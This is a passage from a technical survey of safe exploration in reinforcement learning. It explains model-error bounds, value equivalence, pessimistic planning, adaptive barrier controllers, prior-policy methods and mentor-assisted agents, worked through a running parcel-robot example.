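Many results in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible. Huang and colleagues avoid it by starting each run afresh, and the methods that extend a safe region do so by restricting the class of possible environments. For instance, limiting how quickly safety can change from place to place can rule out environments in which a move is harmful five times and very beneficial the sixth.

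An agent can also give up the guarantee of eventual success. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, and the agent initially thinks there is a one-half probability that this round will never come. At the start, testing the second action is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never testing it. But if a test in round 100 fails, the agent is 99% sure that the second action will never give a reward, and another test is worth at most 0.455. It then always takes the first action, so it will never find out if the second starts giving rewards in round 101. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring like this when exploration can be fatal, and they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

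## How accurate the model has to be

An agent that stops exploring keeps an incomplete model, which may still be good enough for its task. That depends on how errors in predicted transitions cause errors in predicted reward.

### From model error to value error

Suppose the parcel robot plans a run of H steps with a reward between 0 and R at each step. The *value* of a policy is its expected total reward, written J in the real corridor and Ĵ in the robot's model. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the most that the probability of any event differs between them. Let ε be the largest such distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one, over all states and actions.

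The *simulation lemma* bounds the gap between J and Ĵ. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Kearns and Singh, who proved it in 2002. The proof replaces the model with the truth one transition at a time. Imagine a run that follows the true dynamics for its first t transitions and the model for the rest. If the true dynamics also govern the next transition, the robot ends up somewhere different with probability at most ε, and at most (H − t − 1)·R of reward is still to come. Each replacement therefore changes the expected total by at most ε·(H − t − 1)·R. Adding up the replacements gives

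|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε·R·[(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1] = ε·R·H(H − 1)/2

If the predicted reward at each step is also wrong by up to ε_r, the bound grows by only H·ε_r.

With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the predicted value of a 20-step run is wrong by at most 1.9 out of 20. For a 200-step run the bound is 199 out of 200, which is useless. According to the survey, this quadratic growth is why some algorithms run their models for fewer than about ten steps at a time.

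*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual proof somewhat overestimates how errors compound over long runs, and derives a bound that is tight including its constants. The real and simulated runs can separate only once, and the chance that they have done so after t transitions is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Summing this chance over the steps lowers the bound from 1.90 to 1.79 for 20 steps and from 199 to 113 for 200 steps. Some environments reach these lower values, such as a chain of states described in *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on when an agent should trust its world model. The chain pays a reward at every step after the first, while the model wrongly predicts a small chance of dropping out of it each time.

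A tighter analysis therefore can't make long predictions reliable in general. In the lemma's more precise form, which matters for safe exploration, the gap between J and Ĵ equals a sum of prediction errors averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits *in the real environment*, so errors elsewhere don't affect the gap. In the five-cell corridor, for example, models A (the floor continues) and B (the floor drops) both give the correct value for every policy that stays in cells 1 to 4.

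The error can be larger when the robot evaluates a policy other than the one that collected its data. The survey gives a version of the lemma with an extra term for the difference between the two policies. Suppose the model is exact wherever the old policy goes, and a new policy departs from the old one with probability 1% at each step. Predictions are correct up to the first departure and could be completely wrong afterwards, so the estimated value of a 20-step run could be off by 0.01 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 2.1, which is more than a uniform model error of 1% could cause.

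### Enough accuracy to choose, and enough to be safe

The robot only needs to know the order of the policies to choose between them. If every predicted value is within 1.9 of the truth, a policy with a predicted lead of more than 3.8 really is better. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that the agent picks the best option if its true lead is more than twice the value error. If the lead is smaller, the agent may choose wrongly, but it loses at most twice the value error. A tiny model error can reverse the order of two nearly equal actions, but the agent then loses almost no value by choosing the worse one.

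Safety constraints can require a more accurate model. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) extends the lemma to the quantity that each safety constraint limits. Suppose the robot has to keep the probability of a fall during a 20-step run below 1%. There are 19 transitions, so with ε = 0.01 the predicted probability could be wrong by up to 0.19. Even if the model predicts no falls at all, ε has to be about 0.0005 for the robot to rely on that prediction. With five states, the earlier bound of √(S/n) on the total error requires 12,500 visits to each state-action pair to reach ε = 0.01, and five million to reach 0.0005.

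The robot can be far more accurate if it estimates only the probability that a move causes a fall. If it makes a move 6,000 times without falling, there is 95% confidence that the probability of a fall on that move is below 0.0005. Its estimate of where the move usually leads may still be poor.

### Models that differ but give the same plans

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that, because the simulation lemma is tight, further improvement has to come from changing what the model learns to predict. One option is to leave out details that don't affect any decision.

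Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. Planning algorithms repeatedly compute the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if this calculation gives the same result under both,

r(s, π) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, π)·v(s′) = r̂(s, π) + Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, π)·v(s′)

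for every state s, every policy π in Π and every function v in 𝒱. A planner that uses only these policies and functions can't distinguish the two models.

Suppose the corridor ends in two charging bays that are equally useful to the robot. The command "dock" always leads to the left bay, but the model predicts the right one. The total variation distance between prediction and truth is 1, the largest possible, yet the model gives every policy its correct value. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. MuZero, a program that plays chess, Go and Atari games, learns a model to predict values and rewards without reconstructing the board or the screen.

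Adding policies or functions to the two sets rules out more models. If the sets include all policies and functions, only the true dynamics remain, because the expected value of a function that is 1 at a single state and 0 elsewhere is the probability of reaching that state. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) therefore describes equivalence relative to chosen policies and functions, as the original work does. Liu's result on controller identifiability is similar, since ambiguities in linear dynamics do little harm if they leave the best controller unchanged.

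In safe exploration, Π is the set of policies that the safety filter permits. Models A and B are value equivalent for all of these policies, so the robot can find the best permitted policy without knowing which model is correct. However, it can't tell whether a forbidden policy would be both safe and better. The functions also have to include the safety costs. If the right bay had a loose cable on the floor, a model that confused the bays would still predict the rewards correctly but not the risk.

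An agent can also predict the value of an action directly, without simulating intermediate states. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, a single reward between 0 and 1 depends on the state after H steps. If each simulated step has an error of 0.01 and the final evaluation has an error of 0.02, the value error can reach 0.22 when H = 20. A direct predictor doesn't accumulate error over simulated steps, but its error can be anything for actions missing from its data, and it may need retraining for a new reward.

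### Data that cover one good policy

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log and can't collect more data. The policy its model rates highest may owe that rating to a model error in a region the log barely covers. Zhu and colleagues' bound on an ordinary planner's regret therefore includes both the model's error on the truly best policy and its error on the policy the planner picks.

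*Pessimism* removes the chosen policy's exposure to model error. The agent rates each policy by its lowest value under any plausible model and picks the policy with the highest rating. Suppose a familiar route has a predicted value of 12, give or take 1, and a little-used route has a predicted value of 15, give or take 6. The ordinary planner takes the little-used route, which could be worth only 9. The pessimistic planner compares the lowest values, 11 and 9, and takes the familiar route.

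The guarantee holds if the true model is among the plausible ones. In that case, the chosen policy is worth at least its rating, which is at least as high as the rating of any comparison policy. The comparison policy's rating is below its true value by no more than the uncertainty about that policy. In the example, the agent can therefore do at most 2 worse than the familiar route, however little it knows about the rest of the environment.

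*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) develops this argument. Its learner chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over the models that fit the log almost as well as the best-fitting one. It needs data that cover a single good comparison policy and a model class that contains the true model. One simple measure of coverage is how many times more often a state-action pair occurs under the comparison policy than in the log. If this ratio is at most 10 everywhere, the model's mean squared error along that policy is at most ten times its error on the log. Huang and colleagues' agent needed much broader data because it had to prepare for any reward.

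A pessimistic agent with only the filtered corridor log would match every policy confined to cells 1 to 4 but would never try to reach cell 5. An agent that can still collect data has a reason to be optimistic about reward but pessimistic about safety, because pessimism about reward would also discourage safe tests.

Rating each policy separately can be too cautious. Suppose two routes share a slippery stretch, and their values are 8 and 9 if it is very slippery and 12 and 13 if it isn't. Their ranges, 8 to 12 and 9 to 13, mostly overlap, yet the second route is better by 1 in both cases. Zhu and colleagues instead compute the smallest difference in value between a proposed policy and a reference policy across all plausible models. If that difference is positive, the proposal is an improvement under every one of those models. Their practical rule, called Dual-Frontier, accepts a proposal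 only if its predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the model error plus the error in estimating the advantage. Promising proposals that fail this test are candidates for further measurement.

The agent can use one set of measurements to check any number of later proposals, but the set has to be large. In a world with 16 states, four actions and runs of four steps, certifying an advantage worth 10% of the maximum reward takes about 8,800 samples of each state-action pair by the paper's formula, or 565,000 in total. More importantly for a robot behind a safety filter, certification requires samples of *every* pair, including forbidden ones. If the robot is comparing two permitted policies, it can use the more precise form of the lemma, which requires accurate predictions only for the state-action pairs those policies visit.

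In simulated worlds of this size with up to 12 steps, the rule reduced the share of harmful decisions from 5.10% to 0.30%. Zhu and colleagues also tested a calibrated version on language models that call software tools. By itself, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded on 69.1% of tasks in the BFCL v4 benchmark. Accepting every revision proposed with the world model reduced the success rate to 22.5%, while accepting only those that passed the rule raised it to 78.1%. The calibration assumes that new requests resemble those used to set the thresholds, which is plausible for a benchmark but not for an agent's first step outside its safe set.

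### Staying safe while the estimates are wrong

Some controllers guarantee safety without ever learning the correct parameters. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* illustrates this with simulated vehicles. The controller estimates unknown constants, such as air resistance, and uses its current estimates to predict how a safety margin, which must stay positive, will change. It requires the predicted margin to shrink more slowly the closer it gets to zero.

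Wrong estimates could make this rule fail, so the controller also adjusts them for safety. As the margin h shrinks, the controller pushes the estimates towards values that make the situation look more dangerous, and the push grows roughly as 1/h. The proof combines the margin, the control error and the estimation error into one quantity that becomes infinite when h reaches zero. The adjustments cancel the unknown terms in this quantity's growth rate, and the remaining rate is finite over any finite period. The quantity therefore can't become infinite, so h can't reach zero, even if the estimates never approach the true values.

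In the first simulation, a car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another. Its resistance in newtons is 7 + 6v + 5v², where v is its speed in metres per second, and the controller isn't given the three coefficients. At a steady 10 metres per second, the resistance is 567 newtons. Coefficients of 17, 5 and 5 give the same figure, so driving at that speed can't show which set is right. The difference hardly matters for safety, because even at 20 metres per second the two sets differ by only 10 newtons on a car of 1,650 kilograms. The estimates never converged, but the car stayed safe. It came within 0.17 metres of the limit, whereas a controller that always allowed for the worst case never came closer than 2.81 metres.

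In another simulation, a robot drives around an obstacle while an unknown drift pushes it sideways. The estimates did converge, and the robot reached its goal in 7.42 seconds, compared with 8.40 for the worst-case controller. The paper attributes the convergence to the curved path, but the drift adds directly to the robot's velocity in the same way everywhere, so a straight path would also have revealed it. The two simulations differ mainly in how the unknown constants enter the dynamics.

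The guarantee assumes that the constants don't change, that they enter the equations linearly and that the controller can always affect the margin directly. The feasibility proof also places no limit on the control force, although the simulated car could brake and accelerate with a force of at most a quarter of its weight. The tests were all simulations, but they show why identifying the constants is a stronger requirement than staying safe. To stay safe, the controller needs to predict well enough how the margin will change, which may depend on a single combination of many unknowns.

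### What competence at many goals requires

The case for accurate models is strongest for agents that must do many different tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that the environment's dynamics can be inferred from such an agent's behaviour, whether or not its designers gave it a model.

They consider goals made of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as reaching cell 3 and then returning to cell 1, and alternatives between such sequences. The *depth* n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. For every goal up to this depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Anyone who can see which actions the agent would choose for each goal can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

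√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the robot a series of bets. Suppose "right" from cell 2 succeeds 90% of the time. In each bet, the robot has to attempt the move 100 times, and its first action commits it to aiming for either at most k successes or more than k, where k changes from bet to bet. A competent robot chooses "more than k" when k is well below 90 and "at most k" when k is well above it. We can estimate the probability from the k at which it switches, without looking inside the robot.

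With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error for this move is at most 0.045. But for a fall with a probability of 0.001, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. Reducing the bound to 0.0005 would require goals with about 8,900 sub-goals. An agent can therefore be competent at fairly long tasks while knowing little about rare accidents. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that only pursues goals for the next state need not encode any useful model. For example, to reach cell 3 in one step, the robot picks "right" whether that works 90% or 60% of the time.

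The original theorem assumes a deterministic agent that sees the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the extension requires δ below one half and gives less accurate estimates. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller collection of goals, those offering a choice between only two sequences, is enough to achieve an error of order (log n)/n.

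Real agents may not meet even the weaker requirements. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mainly objects that competence at *all* goals is out of reach as goals get deeper. It proves that, for any δ below 1, every imperfect deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and goal fails the standard at some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 300 sub-goals does only about 5% as well as possible on the whole sequence.

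They instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best success probability depends only on that transition. For the move with a 90% success rate, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, their error bound is about 0.017. Most of that bound comes from the agent's imperfect performance and would remain however deep the goals were. Their algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can test an agent in a known environment but can't learn an unknown one. They report that any model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour must differ noticeably from the truth outside the certified transitions.

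### When a failure does not reveal its cause

These theorems assume that an observer can ask how the agent would act for many goals. A log of ordinary operation provides much less information. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a log may not even be enough to tell whether a poor result comes from the agent's model or its planning.

The construction is equivalent to a robot choosing which of three chutes to send a parcel down. Chute 1 never works, chute 2 works with an unknown probability p, and chute 3 always works. The robot's model predicts that all three fail. Its planner considers only chutes 1 and 2 and breaks ties in favour of chute 1, so the robot always uses chute 1 and gets no reward. With a correct model, the same planner would have used chute 2 and succeeded with probability p. If p = 0.9, the wrong model accounts for 90% of the loss and the limited planner for 10%. If p = 0, the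 planner accounts for all of it.

The log is the same in every case, because the robot never tries chute 2. The model's predictions for the chute the robot does use are perfect. Any estimate of the planner's share of the loss based on the log alone could be wrong by at least half the total loss, even if the analyst knows exactly how the planner and the model work. Repeated trials of chute 2 solve the problem. In 400 pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in one untried action, targeted trials raised the accuracy of the diagnosis from 50.25%, about chance, to 100%.

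### Goals inside the safe set

The theorems on general agents apply to a safe agent only within the region where it can act. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if the environment contains a pit it can't leave. But a safe set can qualify as a separate environment if its permitted actions never lead out of it and every state in it can be reached from every other. Turchetta and colleagues meet the second condition by requiring a safe way into each state and a safe way back.

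For a robot confined to cells 1 to 4, competence then means doing nearly as well as the best permitted policy on every goal within those cells. A robot that meets this standard for deep goals must encode accurate probabilities for its moves there. It need not encode anything about the floor beyond cell 4, because models A and B agree on all of its goals. A robot that makes only one kind of delivery can encode even less, because any value-equivalent model is sufficient.

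The result of Zhu and colleagues applies to both permitted and blocked actions. Engineers can have the robot test chute 2 if it is permitted but untried. But if a filter blocks the chute because it might jam and start a fire, the robot can't run the test that would show whether its model or its planner is at fault, so the engineers need other evidence.

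## Using prior knowledge, simulators and human help in place of risky trials

When an agent isn't allowed to find something out by acting, it has to rely on an assumption, on data that someone else collected, or on a person who already knows. Any of these can settle a question that the agent's own log leaves open, but the agent usually can't use that log to check whether the answer is right.

In the wide corridor, a log of driving under u = −0.8x establishes only that a − 0.8b = 0.5, where a depends on the slope of the floor and b is the strength of the steering. If a surveyor measures the slope and finds a = 0.9, then b must be 0.5, and the robot needs no random steering. If an engineer instead assumes, without measuring, that the floor is level and a = 1, the same log gives b = 0.625. If the floor is really domed, with a = 1.3 and b = 1, this wrong model fits the log as well as the true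 one. But it predicts that each deviation will shrink by 12.5% per step under the battery-saving rule u = −0.2x, when it will actually grow.

### What a simulator leaves to be measured

A simulator supplies many such assumptions. Engineers can usually write down a machine's shape, weight and equations of motion, which reduces an unknown function to a few unknown numbers. They still have to estimate some of these on the real system, especially those that vary between machines or from day to day, such as tyre friction, motor strength, control delay and the weight of the load. They can measure some without risky driving, for example by dragging the robot across the floor with a spring scale to measure friction. They can estimate others only while the robot is moving, and the permitted motions must vary enough to distinguish their effects.

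A designer can treat a machine's unmeasured physical parameters as ranges. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) did this for several simulated machines in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. For a task in which a cart must swing a pole upright, they trained the first policy in simulators whose pole length differed from the nominal value by up to 0.1 and whose motor gearing differed by up to 1. They also increased the penalty for any action whose result differed between simulators, so the policy learned to avoid actions whose outcomes depend on the unmeasured parameters.

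More generally, a simulator can be described as a predicted next state plus a bound u(s, a) on how far the real next state can be from it. Before the first real action, every model within that bound is plausible. Nobody can confirm u for untried actions, so it must be taken on trust, like the constant L in methods that extend a safe region.

Varying a simulator's parameters doesn't help if the simulator omits a mechanism. Suppose the simulated car always goes where its front wheels point. A turn with a radius of 2 metres requires a sideways acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared at a speed of 1 metre per second, and 4.5 at 3 metres per second. If the tyres can provide only 4, the real car skids at the higher speed. Changing the simulated car's motor strength or wheelbase never makes it skid, so all the varied simulators wrongly predict that the car will make the turn, even though they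 would fit a log of slow driving well.

Wendl and colleagues tested an omission of this kind. They trained a policy for a small race car in a simulator that left out the interaction between tyres and ground, then continued training in one that included it. The average cost stayed within its limit throughout. The first policy was evidently cautious enough for that car and those obstacles, but a less cautious policy or a slipperier floor could have given a different result. Tyres also give some warning, unlike the step beyond cell 4. They slip slightly before they lose their grip, so engineers who raise the speed gradually can watch the prediction errors grow.

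A software agent can instead practise in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes can't reach real systems. This is safe only if the sandbox has no open connection to the outside. Otherwise, an action that the designers regard as a test can have real consequences. Uneventful runs don't prove that the sandbox is closed, because an agent that has never tried a connection leaves the same log whether that connection is open or closed.

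### Learning from other people's actions

A log from someone who was free to take the forbidden action can supply the missing evidence. One recorded crossing from cell 4 to cell 5 would rule out model B, in which the robot always falls, if nobody has changed the floor since.

Skilled operators, however, tend to produce logs that cover a narrow range of situations, because they rarely get into trouble. If an operator always stays within 10 centimetres of the centre line, the log contains no example of recovering from a deviation of 50 centimetres. A robot that copies the operator with small errors can drift that far and have no demonstration to follow. Pessimistic planning discourages the robot from entering such places but doesn't provide a way to get out of them.

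A log can also mislead an agent about actions that the log covers well. Suppose there really is a step beyond cell 4, and staff lay a board across it on half of all days. The operator can see the board, crosses whenever it is there, and otherwise stays in cell 4. The robot's log records the cell and the action but not the board. Over 200 days, the operator visits cell 4 once a day, crosses 100 times and never falls. The robot concludes that crossing is safe, but if it crosses on every visit, it will fall on half of them. If it matches only the operator's frequency, by crossing at random on half its visits, it will fall on a quarter of all visits.

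This is *confounding*, which means that something the learner can't see affects both the demonstrator's choice and the result. More data makes the learner more confident in a wrong estimate. After 100 crossings without a fall, the usual calculation gives 95% confidence that the probability of a fall is below 3%. After 3,000 crossings, that bound drops to 0.1%, but the robot's true risk if it always crosses is still 50%.

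The log still puts an upper limit on the risk of crossing. The operator crossed on a share q of visits, always safely. On the other visits, crossing might have been safe every time or never. If the robot's visits are like the operator's, always crossing therefore succeeds with a probability between q and 1. With q = 0.5, this range is too wide to be much use. If the operator had crossed on 99% of visits, the robot would know that at least 99% of crossings succeed, but the risk could still be as high as 1%, far above one in a million.

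A sensor that records the board would remove the problem. The operator could also drive using only the robot's camera, so that the robot records everything the operator knows. But if the camera doesn't show the board, the operator loses the information that made the demonstrations safe.

### Starting from a cautious policy

An agent can use a simulator or a log to learn a cautious policy, then rely on that policy while it looks for a better one. Wendl and colleagues call their algorithm for this SOOPER. It starts with a *prior policy* that is safe but earns little, and the constraint is an expected-cost budget d for each run. Before each action a that the agent proposes in state s at step t, it checks whether

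cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and Q(s, a) is a cautious estimate of the expected cost of taking action a in state s and following the prior policy from then on. If the check fails, the agent follows the prior policy instead.

Suppose the parcel robot has a budget of 1, has used 0.3 and is considering a shortcut. Ignoring discounting, its model predicts a cost of 0.4 for entering the shortcut and then driving cautiously, plus 0.5 to allow for uncertainty. The total is 1.2, which exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. If later data reduce the allowance to 0.2, the total is 0.9 and the robot can enter. Once there, it can hand control to the prior policy and stay within the budget, because the check already included the cost of doing so.

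To estimate Q, SOOPER runs the prior policy in the learned model and adds a penalty of λ times the model uncertainty at each step. This is much easier than searching for the worst plausible model, but the safety theorem requires a very large λ. With γ = 0.99 and four state variables, model uncertainty equal to 1% of the noise's standard deviation adds at least 3β times the maximum cost per step, where β is the width of the confidence intervals in standard deviations. With λ this large, an agent would rely on its prior policy until its model was extremely accurate. In experiments on the pole task, increasing λ made the agent keep to the limit more reliably but reduced its reward.

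The agent does its risky exploration inside the learned model, where crashes do no damage. A simulated run ends whenever the check would switch to the prior policy, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of what that policy would earn from there. This gives the agent an incentive to avoid triggering the prior policy wherever it can do better alone. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states and actions, which leads it to explore where it could extend the set of certified policies, even if it expects little reward there. When simulated runs did not end early, the agent had no signal that it was triggering the prior policy, and in two tasks it kept incurring high costs.

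Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every run. They also bound the total regret over N runs by a constant times Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics and grows with N. The bound on average regret per run therefore goes to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). Γ grows slowly enough for the smoothest common kernel, but not for the rougher Matérn-5/2 kernel under the standard growth rates, so the theorem gives no useful rate for that kernel.

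The theorems assume Gaussian noise, a reset after each run, and known bounds on how quickly the dynamics vary. They also require the prior policy to be safe under every model that is plausible at the start, and to have an expected cost from every state no higher than that of the best safe policy. A policy that performs well only on its usual route doesn't meet these conditions, and the robot may need to use the policy in states that the policy would never have reached by itself.

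The prior policy must also vary its actions at random, for much the same reason that random steering helped in the wide corridor. The agent learns from the prior policy's actions when that policy takes over, so these actions have to overlap with those the best policy would have taken. The regret bound includes a factor of exp(D²/(2σₐ²)), where D is the size of the action range and σₐ is the standard deviation of the prior policy's random variation. For D = 2, this factor is about 7 when σₐ = 1 and about 5 × 10²¹ when σₐ = 0.2. This is only an upper bound, but if the prior policy hardly varies, the bound is too large to guarantee much about how fast the agent learns.

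The experiments use a set of neural networks as the model and measure uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. In five simulated tasks where the training simulator differed from the test environment, SOOPER kept the average cost within its limit throughout learning. It matched or outperformed every competing method that also stayed within the limit. In another task, it started from a policy learned from two million logged transitions and again improved on it without exceeding the limit.

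Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled car, which had to drive around three tyres to a goal while choosing an action 60 times a second. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, the car roughly doubled its reward while keeping within the cost limit, averaged over five repetitions. They then used the simulator-trained policy to collect 25,000 real transitions, about ten minutes of driving, and trained a new prior policy from those data alone. SOOPER improved on this policy too. The car may still have touched tyres while keeping within the limit, because the cost of a collision depends on the car's kinetic energy and a gentle touch adds little.

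The prior policy also helped the agent find its goal. In one test, the goal shrank to half its original radius. An agent that used the prior policy only as a fallback, and otherwise learned from scratch, failed to learn the task within 200 runs. Another agent started from the prior policy but used simple braking as its fallback. It stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

### Handing the decision to a mentor

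Help from a person who knows the answer can make the risky trial unnecessary. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that can let a mentor choose its next action. The agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value among those models. In the five-cell corridor, if β = 0.85, a robot with 90% confidence in model A keeps only A and drives to cell 5. If β = 0.95, it keeps both models and waits in cell 4.

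To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world model and one possible mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random threshold, the mentor chooses the next action. The agent also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero.

Suppose the robot waiting in cell 4 thinks the mentor is equally likely to cross or stay. Under model A, a crossing mentor would earn about 1 per step, compared with the robot's 0.4. If the threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the difference of 0.6 exceeds it 30% of the time. The robot asks with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 13.5% at each step, or about once every seven steps. If the mentor crosses safely, the robot can rule out model B. If the mentor stays, the robot has no reason to ask again, provided it knows that the mentor always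 does the same thing in the same situation.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it asking the mentor goes to zero. They give no bound on how long this takes or how many questions the agent asks. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and ½, the agent eventually chooses the larger reward more than half the time.

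Their safety result covers any event E that hasn't happened yet, such as a fall. Consider a model that matches the true environment until E happens and pays nothing afterwards, and let w be its initial probability. The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

(1 − β) / w

Data collected before E can't make this model less probable relative to the truth, just as the filtered corridor log couldn't separate A from B. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps the model and never chooses E while another action has a worst-case value above zero. The designer doesn't have to describe E in advance. But if w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β = 0.99999999, and an agent that pessimistic must plan for very improbable models.

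The guarantee assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models and that a program could detect E within limited time and memory. It doesn't cover events that the mentor causes. In practice, the agent can be computed only for very simple sets of models.

### How many questions safety requires

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give bounds on the number of questions an agent asks a mentor. At each of T steps, the agent faces a situation described by n numbers and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes this probability. Multiplying the probabilities across all steps gives the chance of surviving the whole run, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's.

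The guarantee relies on the assumption that advice carries over between similar situations, so that using the mentor's answer from a situation at distance r adds at most L·r to the risk. Unlike the robot on the ramp, the agent doesn't need to know L, but the guarantee gets weaker as L grows.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks questions on a vanishing share of steps, the worst-case regret goes to 1, so a catastrophe is almost certain even though the mentor would have avoided it. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrongly in those about half the time. With L = 1, each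 wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so about 450,000 wrong guesses reduce the chance of surviving to around 1 in 77,000.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in ordinary online prediction. The agent must know this class, and for some classes the situations must also not be too concentrated in one place. The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and improves its predictions by asking the mentor at random times. It also asks whenever the mentor has never recommended the predicted action in a sufficiently similar situation. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity test limits the risk of each mistake. As the number of steps grows, both the regret and the share of steps with a question go to zero.

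Avoiding catastrophe doesn't guarantee a good reward, since a robot that never moves may be safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward, in a single run without resets.

They prove that if an algorithm's total added risk in the catastrophe problem is at most R, its total reward is at most (T + 1)·R below the mentor's. The agent never sees the risks, so the bound R holds for every admissible assignment of risks, including those that measure how far the agent's next state is likely to differ from the one the mentor's action would have produced. The agent therefore stays in much the same states as the mentor and earns a similar reward.

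The number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 result and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 one. For a million steps, with all other factors set to 1, this gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions, 2024 result | Questions, 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 534,000 | 316,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |

With ten numbers, even the better bound allows the agent to ask for help on more than half of all steps, and the share would fall to a tenth only after 10²² steps. These are upper bounds for the hardest cases. The 2025 paper suggests that starting with recorded data could lower them considerably, because the agent would no longer have to ask about every kind of situation. According to the paper, the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is.

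Neither algorithm identifies the dynamics. They learn what the mentor does and don't observe rewards, so they provide no way to find a better policy than the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter's agent can find a better policy because it also learns from rewards. The 2025 paper describes another such result, by Kosoy (2019), for a finite set of possible environments. That result requires a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

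All three guarantees also assume that the mentor's choice depends only on what the agent can observe. The hidden board beyond cell 4 violates this assumption. If the mentor says "right" on a day when the board is there, the robot may reuse that answer on a day when it isn't. The two situations look identical to the robot, so the similarity test won't make it ask again.

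## Tests on neural-network agents

Many guarantees for safe exploration assume that the agent models its dynamics with a Gaussian process. The computing time for this grows with the cube of the number of data points, which makes it impractical for an agent that learns from camera images and may need millions of transitions. Researchers therefore use neural networks instead. As in the theory, the agent keeps several models that fit the data, estimates its own uncertainty and checks policies in simulation before using them. The proofs don't cover these versions, so the evidence for their safety comes from experiments.

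### A few networks in place of every plausible model

An *ensemble* is a small group of networks, often five, that learn the dynamics from the same data but start from different random weights. The agent treats them as its plausible models and uses the spread of their predictions, called *disagreement*, as its estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks predict that a steering command will move the parcel robot by 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10 centimetres. The average is 6 centimetres, and the standard deviation of 2.1 centimetres is the estimated uncertainty.

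The agent checks a policy by running *imagined rollouts*. It starts from a recorded state, uses the policy to choose an action, takes a network's prediction as the next state, and repeats this while adding up the predicted costs. A pessimistic agent accepts the policy only if the highest total from any network is within the limit.

A common shortcut is to pick a new network at random for each step of a rollout, but this can hide a danger. Suppose one network has learned the dished floor and another the domed floor, and the robot is checking the battery-saving rule u = −0.2x from a position 10 centimetres off-centre. Used on its own, the domed network predicts that the robot will reach the wall, one metre away, in 25 steps. If the rollout switches networks at random, the robot's distance from the centre typically shrinks by about 6% per step. Ignoring bumps, the robot then reaches the wall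 within 25 steps only if the domed network is drawn every time, a one-in-34-million chance. The real floor doesn't change from step to step, so each rollout should use the same network throughout.

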